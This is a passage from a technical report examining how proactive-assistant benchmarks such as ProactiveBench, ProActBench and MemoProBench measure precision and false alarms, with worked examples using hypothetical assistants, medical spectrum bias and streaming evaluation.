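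On ProactiveBench, the implied base rate varies much more. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. For seven of the eight models, whole-number counts totaling 227 events reproduce every score to within 0.01 percentage points. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the counts total the full 233. The counts, base rates and false positive rates are again calculated from the published scores. In the table, "False-Alarm" is the score Lu and colleagues publish under that name, and "Proactive" marks the models they fine-tuned.

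| Model | Proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Needs missed | Correct silences | Implied b | False-Alarm | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 66 | 94 | 0.40 | 63% | 31% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 93 | 112 | 2 | 20 | 0.42 | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 145 | 0 | 3 | 0.35 | 65% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 2 | 9 | 0.47 | 52% | 93% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87 | 141 | 1 | 4 | 0.38 | 62% | 97% |
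| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Proactive | 105 | 106 | 1 | 15 | 0.47 | 50% | 88% |
| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 126 | 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 111 | 112 | 0 | 4 | 0.49 | 50% | 97% |

The events were essentially the same for every model, so a fixed set of correct answers would give the same base rate in each row. Instead it runs from 0.35 to 0.49. The reason lies in how the benchmark defines a correct intervention. If the assistant proposes something, the proposal counts as correct when the user accepts it and as a false alarm when the user rejects it. Only if the assistant stays silent does the scoring ask whether the user needed help. (The "user" is a language model that Lu and colleagues trained to imitate human verdicts.)

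Suppose a user is struggling to connect a payment service to a website. One assistant offers a relevant tutorial and the user accepts, so the event counts as one that warranted help. Another assistant offers to tidy the user's browser tabs and the user declines, so the same event counts as one that needed no action. An assistant that makes better offers is therefore tested with a higher base rate of events that warrant help.

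The effect is strongest in an experiment that let models make up to three proposals at once and counted a success if any one was accepted. GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 35% to 65%. Its implied base rate also rose, from 0.35 to 0.63, because many events at which its only proposal had failed now counted as warranted. The false positive rate fell much less, from 98% to 89%. Precision rose because the model's proposals were more likely to include a useful one, not because it got better at judging when to make none.

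Fine-tuning shows the same pattern. Lu and colleagues count their fine-tuned models' lower False-Alarm scores as solid progress in reducing excessive interruptions. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 56% to 50%, but the model still interrupted at 223 of 227 events, down from 225. Users would be disturbed almost as often and would like the suggestions somewhat more.

Scoring by acceptance is reasonable for finding out whether people like what the assistant offers, since a useless suggestion is annoying even when it comes at the right time. But this kind of precision combines the quality of the timing and the content, so changing b in the formula does not correct it for a different base rate. To make that correction, a developer has to label whether each moment calls for help, separately from any proposal. Lu and colleagues had the data to do this for the events they used to train their judge, because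 annotators could state that no task was called for.

### Two meanings of "false alarm"

The False-Alarm score is a false discovery rate, so it equals 1 minus precision in every row of the table, apart from rounding. Only the false positive rate, in the last column, can be used as F in the formula.

The two measures can rank assistants in opposite ways. Claude-3-Sonnet has the second-worst False-Alarm score of the eight models, 63%, but by far the lowest false positive rate, 31%. Its false positive rate is low because it was the only model that usually stayed silent when no help was needed. It made 67 proposals, while the others made more than 200. Its False-Alarm score is poor because it also missed most of the needs, so it made few correct proposals relative to the 42 that were rejected.

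GPT-4o has a better published score, 52%, but it made a proposal at 93% of the events that needed none. That rate would be intolerable over a day of 960 moments with five needs. Claude-3-Sonnet would miss many of the five needs but make far fewer unneeded proposals.

### Reading the base rate from verdicts on timing

Pei and colleagues report neither precision nor recall, so the recovery formula doesn't apply to HALO-Arena. But their annotators recorded whether each rejected intervention came too early or too late, and whether each silence was right, which is enough to roughly count the checkpoints that warranted action. These are the checkpoints where the assistant intervened at a suitable time, even if the help was poor, or where the annotator faulted it for staying silent.

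Gemini3.8-Flash, the model with the highest overall score, was evaluated at 800 checkpoints. Its published rates work out to 559 interventions, of which 84 were too early, 30 too late and 445 timely. It stayed silent at the other 241 checkpoints, and annotators faulted 59 of those silences. Action was therefore warranted at 504 checkpoints (445 + 59), or 63%. The same calculation for the other nine models gives between 55% and 69%, and the average over all ten is 63%.

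The design of the scenarios suggests a similar figure. Each of the 400 scenarios has at least one checkpoint that is too early and one that is too late, so the intended help is timely at no more than 1,360 of the 2,160 checkpoints, or 63%. Some models exceed that limit, so annotators must sometimes have accepted an intervention at a checkpoint the design treated as too early or too late. Their verdicts, like those in ProactiveBench, depended partly on what the assistant had offered. For example, a user may welcome a gentle reminder at a point where they wouldn't want the assistant to send a message on their behalf.

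Because so many checkpoints call for action, precision hides large differences in restraint. When only timing counts, Gemini3.8-Flash has a precision of 80% and a false positive rate of 39%, while Qwen3.8-27B has a precision of 67% and a false positive rate of 99%. Qwen3.8-27B almost never stayed silent, but its precision still looks respectable because almost two thirds of the checkpoints called for action.

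### Verdicts from a simulated user

For PARE-Bench, Nathani and colleagues report how often each assistant made a proposal and how often the simulated user accepted it. They don't report accuracy or recall, and many base rates would fit the two figures they do give. The design does imply a lower limit. If every scenario has at least one moment when the assistant should speak, and no scenario lasts more than ten turns, at least one turn in ten warrants a proposal.

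The published rates are consistent with that. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a proposal in 12.8% of turns and the user accepted 78.2% of them, so about 10% of all turns led to an accepted proposal. GPT-5 made a proposal in 28.1% of turns, and about 20% of all its turns led to an accepted one. At the 10% rate, a phone assistant that decides once a minute would carry out 96 accepted tasks in a 16-hour day.

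The acceptance rate is the benchmark's closest equivalent to precision, and it depends heavily on which model plays the user. GPT-5-mini played the user in the main experiment, and Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of the scenarios with other models in that role. GPT-5-mini accepted 71% of GPT-5's proposals, a small Qwen model accepted 77%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 35%.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest acceptance rate under all three judges, so the test can still show which assistant makes the most acceptable proposals. The absolute rates are much less dependable, since GPT-5's halved under the strictest judge on the same scenarios. Correcting such a rate for the base rate first requires choosing whose standard for a warranted interruption to use.

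## Quiet moments and near misses

The precision formula applies the test's false positive rate F to the whole day. That was reasonable for assistant A, because the developer drew its no-action snapshots at random from the day's 955. But developers who choose decision points discard most of the no-action moments and tend to keep the hard ones.

An assistant might act wrongly at a third of near misses, such as the courier's call in the clinic, and still almost never disturb the user at a quiet moment. A test made of near misses measures only the first rate. Choosing decision points therefore raises measured precision by including too few no-action moments, but also lowers it by including ones that are too difficult.

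### Two tests built on near misses

Tang and colleagues argue that ProAgentBench's timing test is more realistic because its no-action moments resemble real requests for help. This is true for difficult decisions, since someone about to ask a chatbot about a report looks much like someone who is only reading it, and an assistant that can't tell them apart will be a nuisance. But a real working day also contains the inactivity that the developers removed. The published scores imply false positive rates of 50% or more, and these rates apply only to moments that resemble a request for help.

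*ProAct* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) went further and constructed its near misses. Its assistant is a humanoid robot that watches and listens to the person in front of it, and its benchmark, ProActBench, has 40 scripted scenes recorded with the robot in a laboratory. In 30 of them a competent human assistant would step in, for example to warn about a hot kettle. For each of the other ten, called "traps", the researchers took one of the 30 scenes and changed the context just enough to make silence the right response. In one scene the user stands up to leave and needs a reminder about a bag. In the matching trap the user stands up to fetch water, so a robot that reacts to people standing up will speak when it should stay silent.

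The researchers replayed each recording three times. The robot's precision was 0.878 and its recall 0.800, and it stayed silent in 20 of the 30 trap replays. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the system distinguishes genuine need from surface cues. It does so to some extent, since it acted in 25 of 30 replays of the matching scenes (arithmetic from their counts), but it still acted wrongly in a third of the trap replays, which is a lot. Precision is high despite these errors because three quarters of the scenes call for action, so a robot that spoke in every scene would have a precision of 0.75.

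Zhang and colleagues also gave the same recordings to GPT-5.1 without their decision-making framework. It scored 0.600 for precision and 0.500 for recall, which works out to 45 correct interventions and 30 false ones. The model missed half of the real needs, and if all the false interventions came from traps, it spoke in every trap replay.

Even the robot's rate of one third can't serve as F for a phone that decides once a minute, because it is the share of trap sessions with at least one wrong trigger. The robot makes about 20 decisions per session in the scenes that call for action. If trap sessions are as long and each decision is independent, an error rate of only 2% per decision would produce failures in a third of them. The traps are well suited to comparison with their matching scenes, but there are only ten, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this limits their analysis of false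 alarms to that comparison.

### Assistant C

A third hypothetical assistant, C, has a recall of 0.90. It acts wrongly at 30% of near misses and at 0.2% of quiet moments. The day again has 960 moments, five of which warrant an intervention. The other 955 now divide into 40 near misses and 915 quiet moments.

A developer tests C on 100 snapshots, half of them warranted moments and half near misses, then uses the simple formula to forecast precision over the day. The table compares the test and the forecast with what C would do on average.

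| | No-action moments | Correct interventions | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 100 snapshots | 50 near misses | 45 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Day, by the simple formula | 955, all treated as near misses | 4.5 | 286.5 | 0.015 |
| Day, with the true mix | 40 near misses, 915 quiet moments | 4.5 | 13.8 | 0.25 |

The test score is too high by a factor of three, and the "corrected" score is too low by a factor of about sixteen. C raises fewer than one false alarm an hour, which some users might accept from an assistant that catches nine in ten of their needs. A developer who believed the corrected score would expect 18 false alarms an hour and probably abandon C.

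Over the whole day, C acts at 13.8 of the 955 no-action moments, so its false positive rate is 1.4%. Near misses make up 4% of those moments but account for 12 of the 13.8 false alarms. For an assistant like C, a near-miss test therefore covers the decisions that produce most of the false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of 40 near misses in the day. With 10, C's precision would be 0.48, and with 100 it would be 0.12, while the test score would stay at 0.75. To correct the test score properly, a developer needs separate error rates for near misses and quiet moments and an estimate of how common each is.

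### Are near-miss tests conservative?

An assistant tested only on hard cases will usually have a lower false positive rate in ordinary use, as C does (1.4%, down from 30%), but its precision won't necessarily be higher. Developers therefore can't assume that such a test errs on the safe side.

We can compare the two distortions using the odds form of the formula. In the test, C's odds of being right are 3 to 1. The lower base rate over the day divides those odds by 191, and the lower false positive rate multiplies them by about 21. Together, these changes reduce the odds ninefold, to about 1 to 3.

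The two distortions would cancel if the test had about nine near misses for every warranted moment. C's test had one, while the day has eight, plus occasional false alarms in quiet time. More generally, if recall stays the same, a test with equal numbers of warranted moments and near misses can understate precision only if near misses are rarer than warranted moments in use. That seems unlikely for a phone, which receives many calls and messages that could have been important but weren't.

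A near-miss test can also lead to choosing the wrong assistant. Suppose a rival to C has the same recall and acts wrongly at only 20% of near misses, but also acts at 3% of quiet moments. Its precision on the test is 0.82, against 0.75 for C. Over the day it raises 8 false alarms at near misses and 27 in quiet time, so its precision is 0.11, less than half of C's. The ranking reverses because the mix of no-action moments changes, since a change in the base rate alone can't reverse a ranking on precision.

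### The condition the simple formula needs

The simple formula is correct under a condition called label shift, in which two sets of cases differ only in how common each class is. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, uses the other common name for it and gives a formal definition. Let x stand for everything the assistant can observe at a moment, and y for whether an intervention is warranted. Label shift means that

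P(x | y) in the test = P(x | y) in use

for both values of y. In words, the warranted moments in the test look like the warranted moments in use, and the same holds for the no-action moments. Since the assistant decides on the basis of x, its R and F are then the same in both settings, and only b has to change.

Removing no-action moments at random preserves this condition. Tasche gives random removal as an example of how class shares in the data can differ from the true shares, although there the purpose is to make a classifier easier to train. Keeping only near misses, the no-action moments that resemble real needs, breaks the condition. Near misses make up all the no-action moments in C's test but 4% of those in the day. Because of this difference, C's false positive rate differs by a factor of about 21 between the two settings, even though C behaves identically at each kind of moment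 in both.

The formula needs only R and F to carry over, which is a weaker condition than label shift. An assistant that interrupted at random would have the same false positive rate on any set of moments, so the simple formula would work perfectly for it. The formula overcorrects most for assistants that are good at recognising quiet time, and can make a well-behaved assistant look almost as bad as an indiscriminate one.

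Some designs bring daily use closer to the test. *ProAgent* describes smart glasses that use low-power motion and location sensors to decide whether to take a picture every five seconds or only once a minute. Suppose a phone had a similar low-power check that ran C only at the five warranted moments and the 40 near misses. C would then judge 45 moments a day, of which one in nine warrants an intervention. Every no-action moment it judged would be a near miss, as in the test, so the simple formula would give the correct precision, 0.27, which is still far below the test score of 0.75. A real check would also miss some warranted moments and run C at some quiet ones.

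### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors have known since the 1970s that a test's error rates depend on who takes it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that clinical studies can misrepresent a test if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. They found that sensitivity and specificity could vary with the severity and location of the disease, among other things, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. This is usually called spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is a normal property of tests.

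Most diseases are a matter of degree and most tests measure imperfectly, so errors are concentrated among people near the dividing line between having the disease and not having it. False positives often come from conditions that resemble the target. For example, doctors use a blood marker called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure can also raise it. Patients with kidney failure but not heart failure are the near misses of that test, and a study that used only them as controls would find a false positive rate far above the rate in the general population.

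Medical studies often have the opposite problem, with controls who are too easy to distinguish from patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In the first study, 40 infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, in the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Both calculations use the same base rate, so the difference comes entirely from who took part in the studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues conclude that recalculating predictive values for a new prevalence adjusts only partly for the difference between populations.

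Researchers sometimes have little choice but to recruit cases and controls separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues evaluated hearing screening for children starting school in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*. Hearing loss was so rare among the children that the researchers felt compelled to use this design, even though the threat of spectrum bias has made it unpopular as a main evaluation. Researchers can't estimate predictive values directly from such a study, because they decide how many cases and controls it includes. For the same reason, a developer who collects warranted moments and near misses separately can't estimate an assistant's precision in continuous use directly from them.

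The medical literature also casts doubt on the simple formula's other assumption, that recall carries over. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a test developed where disease is common will typically have higher specificity but lower sensitivity where disease is rare. An assistant would similarly raise fewer false alarms per no-action moment, as for C, but miss a larger share of needs.

### When the warranted moments are too easy

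A test can overstate recall because of when the developer freezes the moment. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in studies that try to predict illness. Researchers often compare patients' records from shortly before diagnosis with the records of healthy people. Signs of illness are usually strongest just before diagnosis, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. A doctor seeing a patient doesn't know when a diagnosis will come, or whether it will come at all.

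Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme case, predicting childbirth from insurance claims. They took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 matched women who did not give birth that year. They trained models on one month of each woman's records, taken three months before the birth or before a matched date. The models did well on other records chosen in the same way. But when the researchers used everyone's January records to predict who would give birth that year, performance fell sharply, largely because the models missed births. Many of the women who gave birth in the last months of the year were not yet pregnant in January, and the models classed such women as not giving birth with high confidence. A neural network did better than a simpler model on the first test but worse on the more realistic January test.

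ProAgentBench may have a milder form of this problem. It treats the moments when a user turned to an AI tool as the ones that warrant help. Tang and colleagues searched the ten minutes before each such moment for the screenshots most similar to the conversation that followed. Most of these came shortly before the user turned to the tool, although some came much earlier. A snapshot taken as the user opens a chatbot therefore contains the best clues, but by then the user has already done part of the assistant's job. A useful offer would come sooner, when fewer clues are available.

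If C's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.60 for this reason, its precision over the day would fall from 0.25 to 0.18, and it would miss two of the five needs. This error makes the assistant look better than it is, so it partly offsets the effect of the hard no-action cases on the simple correction.

The same sampling mistake can also cause false alarms. Yuan and colleagues consider a model trained on patients six months before a heart attack. If risk is already high and roughly level throughout the year before the attack, the model will also flag people whose heart attack is much further off. An assistant faces this problem with any need that builds slowly. A reminder to leave for the station is welcome at 17:20 and annoying at 16:40, though the calendar and the timetable look almost the same at both times. The minutes before an interruption is warranted can therefore be near misses, and a test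 that includes only the right minute leaves them out. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling cases at random distances before the event, or drawing several periods from each person's record. A developer could do the same with recordings of a user's day.

### Quiet time that isn't easy

C almost never acts in quiet time, but real assistants may, because software can respond to things a person would ignore. *ProAgent* tested its system and several alternatives on 92 hours of recordings from the daily lives of 20 people. The alternatives often offered help because a product, a menu or a transit sign was in view, whether or not the wearer was interested. Some responded to advertisements in the subway while the wearer was looking at a phone.

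*ProAgent* reduces such errors by comparing successive camera frames. If the view stays much the same, the wearer is probably looking at something, and if it changes quickly, they are probably walking past. A second filter blocks messages that repeat recent ones. Removing both filters nearly doubled the number of reminders but hardly changed F1. Users would notice the extra reminders, so F1 is a poor guide to how an assistant behaves in uneventful time.

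Silence can prompt an assistant to speak. In ProActBench, a user thinking quietly was one of the two traps the robot handled worst. The robot wrongly spoke up in two of three replays, and Zhang and colleagues say it tends to interpret a long silence as a need for encouragement. An observer who knew the user was thinking might have called this a quiet moment.

The ProactiveBench results also support this. Most of the models made proposals at the great majority of events that needed none, including trivial ones, so leaving out the near misses would probably not have lowered their false positive rates much.

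A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant is nearly silent in quiet time, and can't check this with a test that has no quiet moments. Quiet moments are easy to add, because almost any stretch of an ordinary recording will do. On 100 randomly chosen quiet moments, C would usually raise no false alarms, while the other assistant would raise about three.

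## From single moments to hours of streaming

C acts wrongly at 0.2% of quiet moments. In a day's quiet time, that gives about two false alarms if the phone decides once a minute, and about 110 if it decides once a second with the same error rate. A snapshot test would give both versions of C the same false positive rate, because it doesn't measure how often the assistant decides.

### Precision per hour

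Counting by the hour avoids this problem. Let L be the number of warranted interventions per hour, R recall and H false alarms per hour. Each hour, the assistant makes LR correct interventions and H wrong ones, so

precision = LR / (LR + H)

Five needs in 16 hours is a rate (L) of about 0.31 per hour. A has a recall of 0.90, so it correctly detects about 0.28 needs per hour (LR). It also raises about 48 false alarms over the 16-hour day, or 2.98 per hour (H). Its precision is therefore 0.28 / (0.28 + 2.98), or 0.086, the same as before. C raises 0.86 false alarms per hour, and its precision is 0.25.

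The hourly formula doesn't require a count of the moments when the assistant was right to stay silent. That count is arbitrary because the tester could divide an hour into 60 moments or 3,600. The formula also gives developers a target. For at least half of an assistant's interventions to be warranted, its false alarms per hour (H) must not exceed its warranted interventions per hour (LR). At a recall of 0.90, that allows 4.5 false alarms a day, or about one every three and a half hours.

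### How often the assistant decides

A poll is one request from the software for the assistant's decision. If every poll that needs no action has the same chance F of a false alarm, and nothing prevents repeated alarms, H is F times the number of such polls per hour. Assistant A would raise about three false alarms an hour when polled every minute and about 180 when polled every second.

*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model at two polling rates. Its benchmark, MemoProBench, combines short first-person videos with a synthetic year-long record of the user's life, and the assistant must give one reminder at the right time. For example, when the user passes the sparkling water in a shop, the assistant might remind them that there is none left at home. Qwen3.8-27B, which searched the record for relevant events, gave 3.58 alerts per clip when it decided every two seconds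 and 10.17 when it decided every second. The faster version also kept more of the earlier video in view, which may be why the number of alerts more than doubled.

Many of these alerts can come from the same mistake. *ProactEgoMem* describes a cooking clip of just under five minutes in which Gemma4-31B was supposed to track objects as the user moved them. There were seven such events, but the model started tracking 111 times. It often tracked things that never moved, such as an open notebook. It stopped when the user looked away and started again when the object came back into view. At least 104 of the starts were wrong, but the number of separate mistakes was probably much smaller.

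### Mistakes that last

Errors at neighbouring moments are correlated because the evidence hardly changes between them. If A mistakes two copies of one calendar entry for a double booking at 11:00, it will see the same entries at 11:01 and probably make the same mistake. Video frames are similarly repetitive. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video assistant whose software discards the parts of each new frame that closely match the previous one. In the paper's test, 98.65% of the assistant's decisions were the same as when it processed every frame in full.

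Suppose each of A's mistakes lasts ten minutes. Its 5% false positive rate still means about 48 wrong decisions a day, because grouping errors doesn't change their average number. But those wrong decisions now come from about five separate mistakes, and the number of false alarms depends on whether A repeats its alert during the same mistake.

| A's errors | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
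| Separate errors of one minute | 48 | 0.086 |
| Ten-minute errors, with an alert every minute | 48 | 0.086 |
| Ten-minute errors, with one alert for each | 4.8 | 0.49 |

A test of randomly chosen snapshots would find a false positive rate of 5% in all three cases. Multiplying that rate by the number of polls gives the right number of false alarms in the first two cases but ten times too many in the third. If the phone polled A every second, the same calculation would give nearly 2,900 false alarms, but an assistant that alerted once per ten-minute mistake would still raise about five. Faster polling would add to those five only by catching brief errors between the one-minute polls.

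Correlation also affects how false alarms are spread over the day. If A's errors were independent, about 95% of hours would contain at least one false alarm. If they lasted ten minutes each, fewer than a third would, although the total number of wrong decisions would be the same. For the same reason, a developer learns much less about an assistant from 60 consecutive minutes than from 60 minutes taken from different days.

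Estimating the error rate per decision from whole-session results can also mislead. The 2% estimate for the robot in ProActBench assumed that errors were independent. If every failed replay contained ten wrong decisions out of 20, the error rate would be about 17%.

### Pauses after an alert

A developer can limit false alarms by making the assistant pause after each alert. If A's errors are independent, a 30-minute pause reduces its false alarms from 48 to about 18 a day. But A is then paused for about 62% of the day and misses any need that arises during that time, so its recall falls from 0.90 to about 0.34. The pause removes correct and wrong alerts in the same proportion, so precision stays at 0.086.

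A pause improves precision only if false alarms are more clustered than real needs. With ten-minute errors, the same pause would remove roughly nine in ten of A's false alarms but reduce recall to about 0.70, so precision would be a little under one half. Blocking only repeats of the same alert would work better, since recall would stay at 0.90 and precision would be 0.49. But the software would have to recognise a repeat even when the assistant words it differently.

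In the assistant that Yang and colleagues describe, one model decides when to speak and another writes the response. A new response can't start while the second model is busy. This very short pause prevents some immediate repeats, but it doesn't prevent repeats after the response is finished.

### Matching alerts to needs

In a streaming test, the tester must decide which alert answers which need. A common method has four steps:

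1. Labellers list every warranted intervention and mark the time window in which it would be useful.
2. The tester records when each alert begins.
3. Software pairs alerts with windows one to one, making as many pairs as possible.
4. Each pair counts as a correct intervention, each unpaired window as a miss and each unpaired alert as a false alarm.

In the two hours around the clinic appointment, from 13:30 to 15:30, the assistant should intervene twice. It should let the school's call ring at 14:10, and between 14:45 and 14:55 it should offer to warn the person the user is meeting at 15:00.

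| Time | What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Lets the courier's call ring | False alarm |
| 14:10 | Lets the school's call ring | Correct |
| 14:12 | Announces that the school called | False alarm (late repeat) |
| 14:40 | Offers to warn the 15:00 contact | False alarm (early) |
| 14:48 | Makes the offer again | Correct |
| 14:52 | Makes the offer a third time | False alarm (repeat) |

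Recall is perfect, but only two of the six alerts are correct. L is 1 and H is 2, so the hourly formula also gives a precision of one third. If the assistant had made its offer only at 14:40, that one alert would have caused both a false alarm and a miss.

The result depends on how wide the windows are and what counts as a match. Zeng and colleagues accept an alert up to two seconds after the window ends, because their assistant can decide only once every two seconds. *ProactEgoMem* requires an alert to match the event in meaning as well as time, as judged by a language model. Yang and colleagues check only the time for their F1 scores, so a useless remark at the right moment counts as correct.

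Early alerts can be a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested their timing model, StreamingJev, on 250 questions from the StreamingBench benchmark. They scored only the first response to each question and counted it as on time if it came within two seconds of the reference time. The model was on time for 143 questions, early for 71 and late for 10, and it never responded to the other 26. A test that checked the model only at the reference time would not have revealed any of the early responses.

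### Stricter and looser rules for repeats

MemoProBench penalizes repeats more severely. A clip counts as "Perfect" only if the assistant speaks exactly once, within the window and with suitable content. If the object that prompts the reminder disappears for more than eight seconds and then returns, no new window opens. An assistant that gives the right reminder three times fails the clip because, Zeng and colleagues argue, two of the interruptions were unnecessary.

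This rule makes a large difference. When GPT-5.3-Chat had as much of the user's history as would fit in its context, it gave a correct reminder at the right time in 83.9% of clips. But it spoke more than once in 99.9% of clips, and its Perfect score was zero. Qwen3.8-27B with a search of the history gave a correct reminder in 42.5% of clips and had a Perfect score of 7.0%. The best system, which the researchers trained to avoid early and repeated alerts, gave a correct reminder in 54.0% of clips and had a Perfect score of 42.4%.

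A Perfect score can't be used in the hourly formula, because a clip with two alerts fails just as one with twenty does. But the published figures are enough to estimate precision under one-to-one matching. Each successful clip contributes one correct alert, so precision is the share of successful clips divided by the average number of alerts per clip. This gives about 12% for Qwen3.8-27B with search and 60% for the trained system, which spoke 0.90 times per clip.

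Some other scores don't penalise repeats within the window. *BLIP-Live* (2026) examines two of them, PAUC and ESTP-F1. PAUC rewards correct answers given early in the window, and is unaffected by repeats there or by anything the assistant says outside it. ESTP-F1 penalises alerts outside the window but not repeats inside it. The paper cites an experiment in which removing a training reward that discouraged repetition raised PAUC and quadrupled the number of duplicate replies.

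Yang and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. When they told the assistants what to watch for, MiniCPM-V-4.6 had the second-highest PAUC of the ten systems but also produced about 20 unmatched responses a minute.

### What earlier alerts change

Resetting the state between checkpoints, as HALO-Arena does, can hide a miss caused by an earlier false alarm. If the assistant wrongly lets the courier's call ring at 14:05 and then pauses interventions for 30 minutes, it will silence the school's call at 14:10. A test that starts from a snapshot of 14:10 would not include the pause, so it might record a correct intervention.

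Past alerts can strongly affect how an assistant behaves. In an experiment on 150 clips, Zeng and colleagues hid the assistant's own earlier reminders from it, and its Perfect score fell from 37.3% to 8.0%. Without that history, the assistant could not tell that it had already spoken. The developer of a snapshot test can include past alerts in the frozen record, but must either invent them or take them from a particular run, and another assistant would have produced a different history.

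Snapshots also make the task easier by selecting the moment for the assistant. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar effect by giving the assistant exactly the memories that justified a reminder. GPT-5.3-Chat had a Perfect score of 96% when these memories appeared only during the right window, but 38% when they were available throughout the clip. The model made a decision at every step in both versions, but in the first, the arrival of the memories signaled when to speak.

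A test on a recorded stream includes the assistant's earlier messages but not the user's reactions to them. The person in the video keeps cooking after the tenth useless reminder, although a live user might have muted the assistant after the third. A simulated user could react, but the test would then depend on an assumption about how many useless reminders a user tolerates.

### Similar F1, very different false alarms

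Yang and colleagues compared systems on 200 videos, half filmed from the camera wearer's point of view and half taken from the web. In one condition, the assistant had only a standing role, such as helping a driver understand the surrounding traffic, and had to work out for itself which events mattered. The table shows five of the systems in that condition. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, and the final one is approximate because the researchers averaged false alarms and decisions in different ways.

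| System | F1 | False alarms per minute | False alarms per hour | Decisions per hour | False alarms as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingJev | 33.45% | 0.18 | 11 | 17,100 | 0.06% |
| Same system before timing training | 28.72% | 0.62 | 37 | 17,300 | 0.2% |
| LiveStar-8B | 31.98% | 7.65 | 459 | 1,170 | 39% |
| GPT-6 | 25.66% | 1.32 | 79 | 220 | 36% |
| Dispider | 1.09% | 0.05 | 3 | 2,580 | 0.1% |

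StreamingJev and LiveStar differed by only 1.47 points of F1, but LiveStar raised more than 40 times as many false alarms. Their F1 scores are close because a system that says little and misses many needs can score about the same as one that catches more needs but interrupts constantly. At these rates, StreamingJev would raise about 170 false alarms over a 16-hour day, and LiveStar would raise more than 7,000.

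A low false alarm rate isn't enough either. Dispider had the lowest rate in the table because it produced almost no output, and its F1 was close to zero.

GPT-6 made a decision only about once every 16 seconds, partly because it was slow to respond. It raised far fewer false alarms per hour than LiveStar, though a similar share of its decisions were wrong. If GPT-6 had made decisions as often as StreamingJev, with the same share wrong, it would have raised about 6,000 false alarms an hour. That figure is not a forecast, because errors at neighbouring moments are correlated and the system can't produce overlapping replies. But it shows that GPT-6's low false-alarm count came partly from its low decision rate.

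As Yang and colleagues note, their labels don't cover every useful intervention, so some of the unmatched responses might have helped a real user.

### The same pattern in other streaming tests

*ProactEgoMem* polled 13 models once a second. In its simpler setting, the assistant only had to notify the user about things worth remembering, such as printed information or a tap left running. Inkling-Small had the highest recall, 79.5%, on the task about printed information, but its precision was 1.9%, which works out to about 41 unmatched notifications for every event it was supposed to catch. Qwen3.6-27B had the best F1, 19.0%, on the task about the state of objects. It caught 26.6% of events with a precision of 14.8%, while most models' precision was in the single digits.

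*Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) found a similar problem using its benchmark, SPOT-Bench. Models built to analyse complete videos detected events reliably in a stream, but they also made many predictions that nothing had prompted. Training them to stay silent reduced these predictions but made the models respond late or not at all when something did happen. Training therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between speaking too often and missing needs, although StreamingJev shows that it can sometimes improve both F1 and the false alarm rate.

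### Streaming clips chosen for their events

A streaming test can inflate precision in the same way as a snapshot test if its developers choose eventful clips. *ProactEgoMem* defined its tasks from 4,000 hours of video, but its everyday track contains only 16 hours, in 300 clips averaging 192 seconds. The developers organised the benchmark around clips in which a memory would help the user. The everyday clips contain 1,242 events, or about 78 an hour, roughly 250 times the rate in the day with five needs. The laboratory track has even more, about 213 an hour (both hourly rates are calculated for this report).

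By the hourly formula, A's precision would be 0.96 and C's would be 0.99 at 78 needs an hour, if their recall and false alarms per hour stayed the same. A's precision would then be about as high as its score on the half-and-half snapshot test and eleven times its precision over the day.

The models in *ProactEgoMem* had low precision even with this advantage. If the clips for the state-of-objects task are of average length, Qwen3.6-27B sent about 140 unmatched notifications an hour. If there were five needs a day and its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would fall from 14.8% to about 0.06%.

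That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because busy footage gives the assistant more chances to be wrong, and there would probably be fewer false alarms per hour in a quiet living room. Average precision was lower in the laboratory clips than in the everyday clips (3.2% against 4.5%), even though events were nearly three times as frequent. Models missed more of the laboratory events, but that can't explain the whole drop, which suggests that false alarms per hour rose too.

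Other video benchmarks also leave out most of the uneventful time:

- **MemoProBench:** The evaluation clips normally have one window each, which covers about a third of the clip on average. A single alert at a random time would fall inside it about a third of the time. Another 150 clips call for silence throughout, but they are near misses, because the developers kept the scene and removed the memory that would have justified a reminder. The trained system still spoke in 14% of them.
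- **SPOT-Bench:** About half of the video calls for no response, compared with more than 99% of the 960-moment day.
- **The comparison by Yang and colleagues:** The researchers played each clip from beginning to end instead of cropping it around the answer, which preserves the quiet parts of the clip. But they chose the 200 videos for content that suited the assistants' roles, and not at random.

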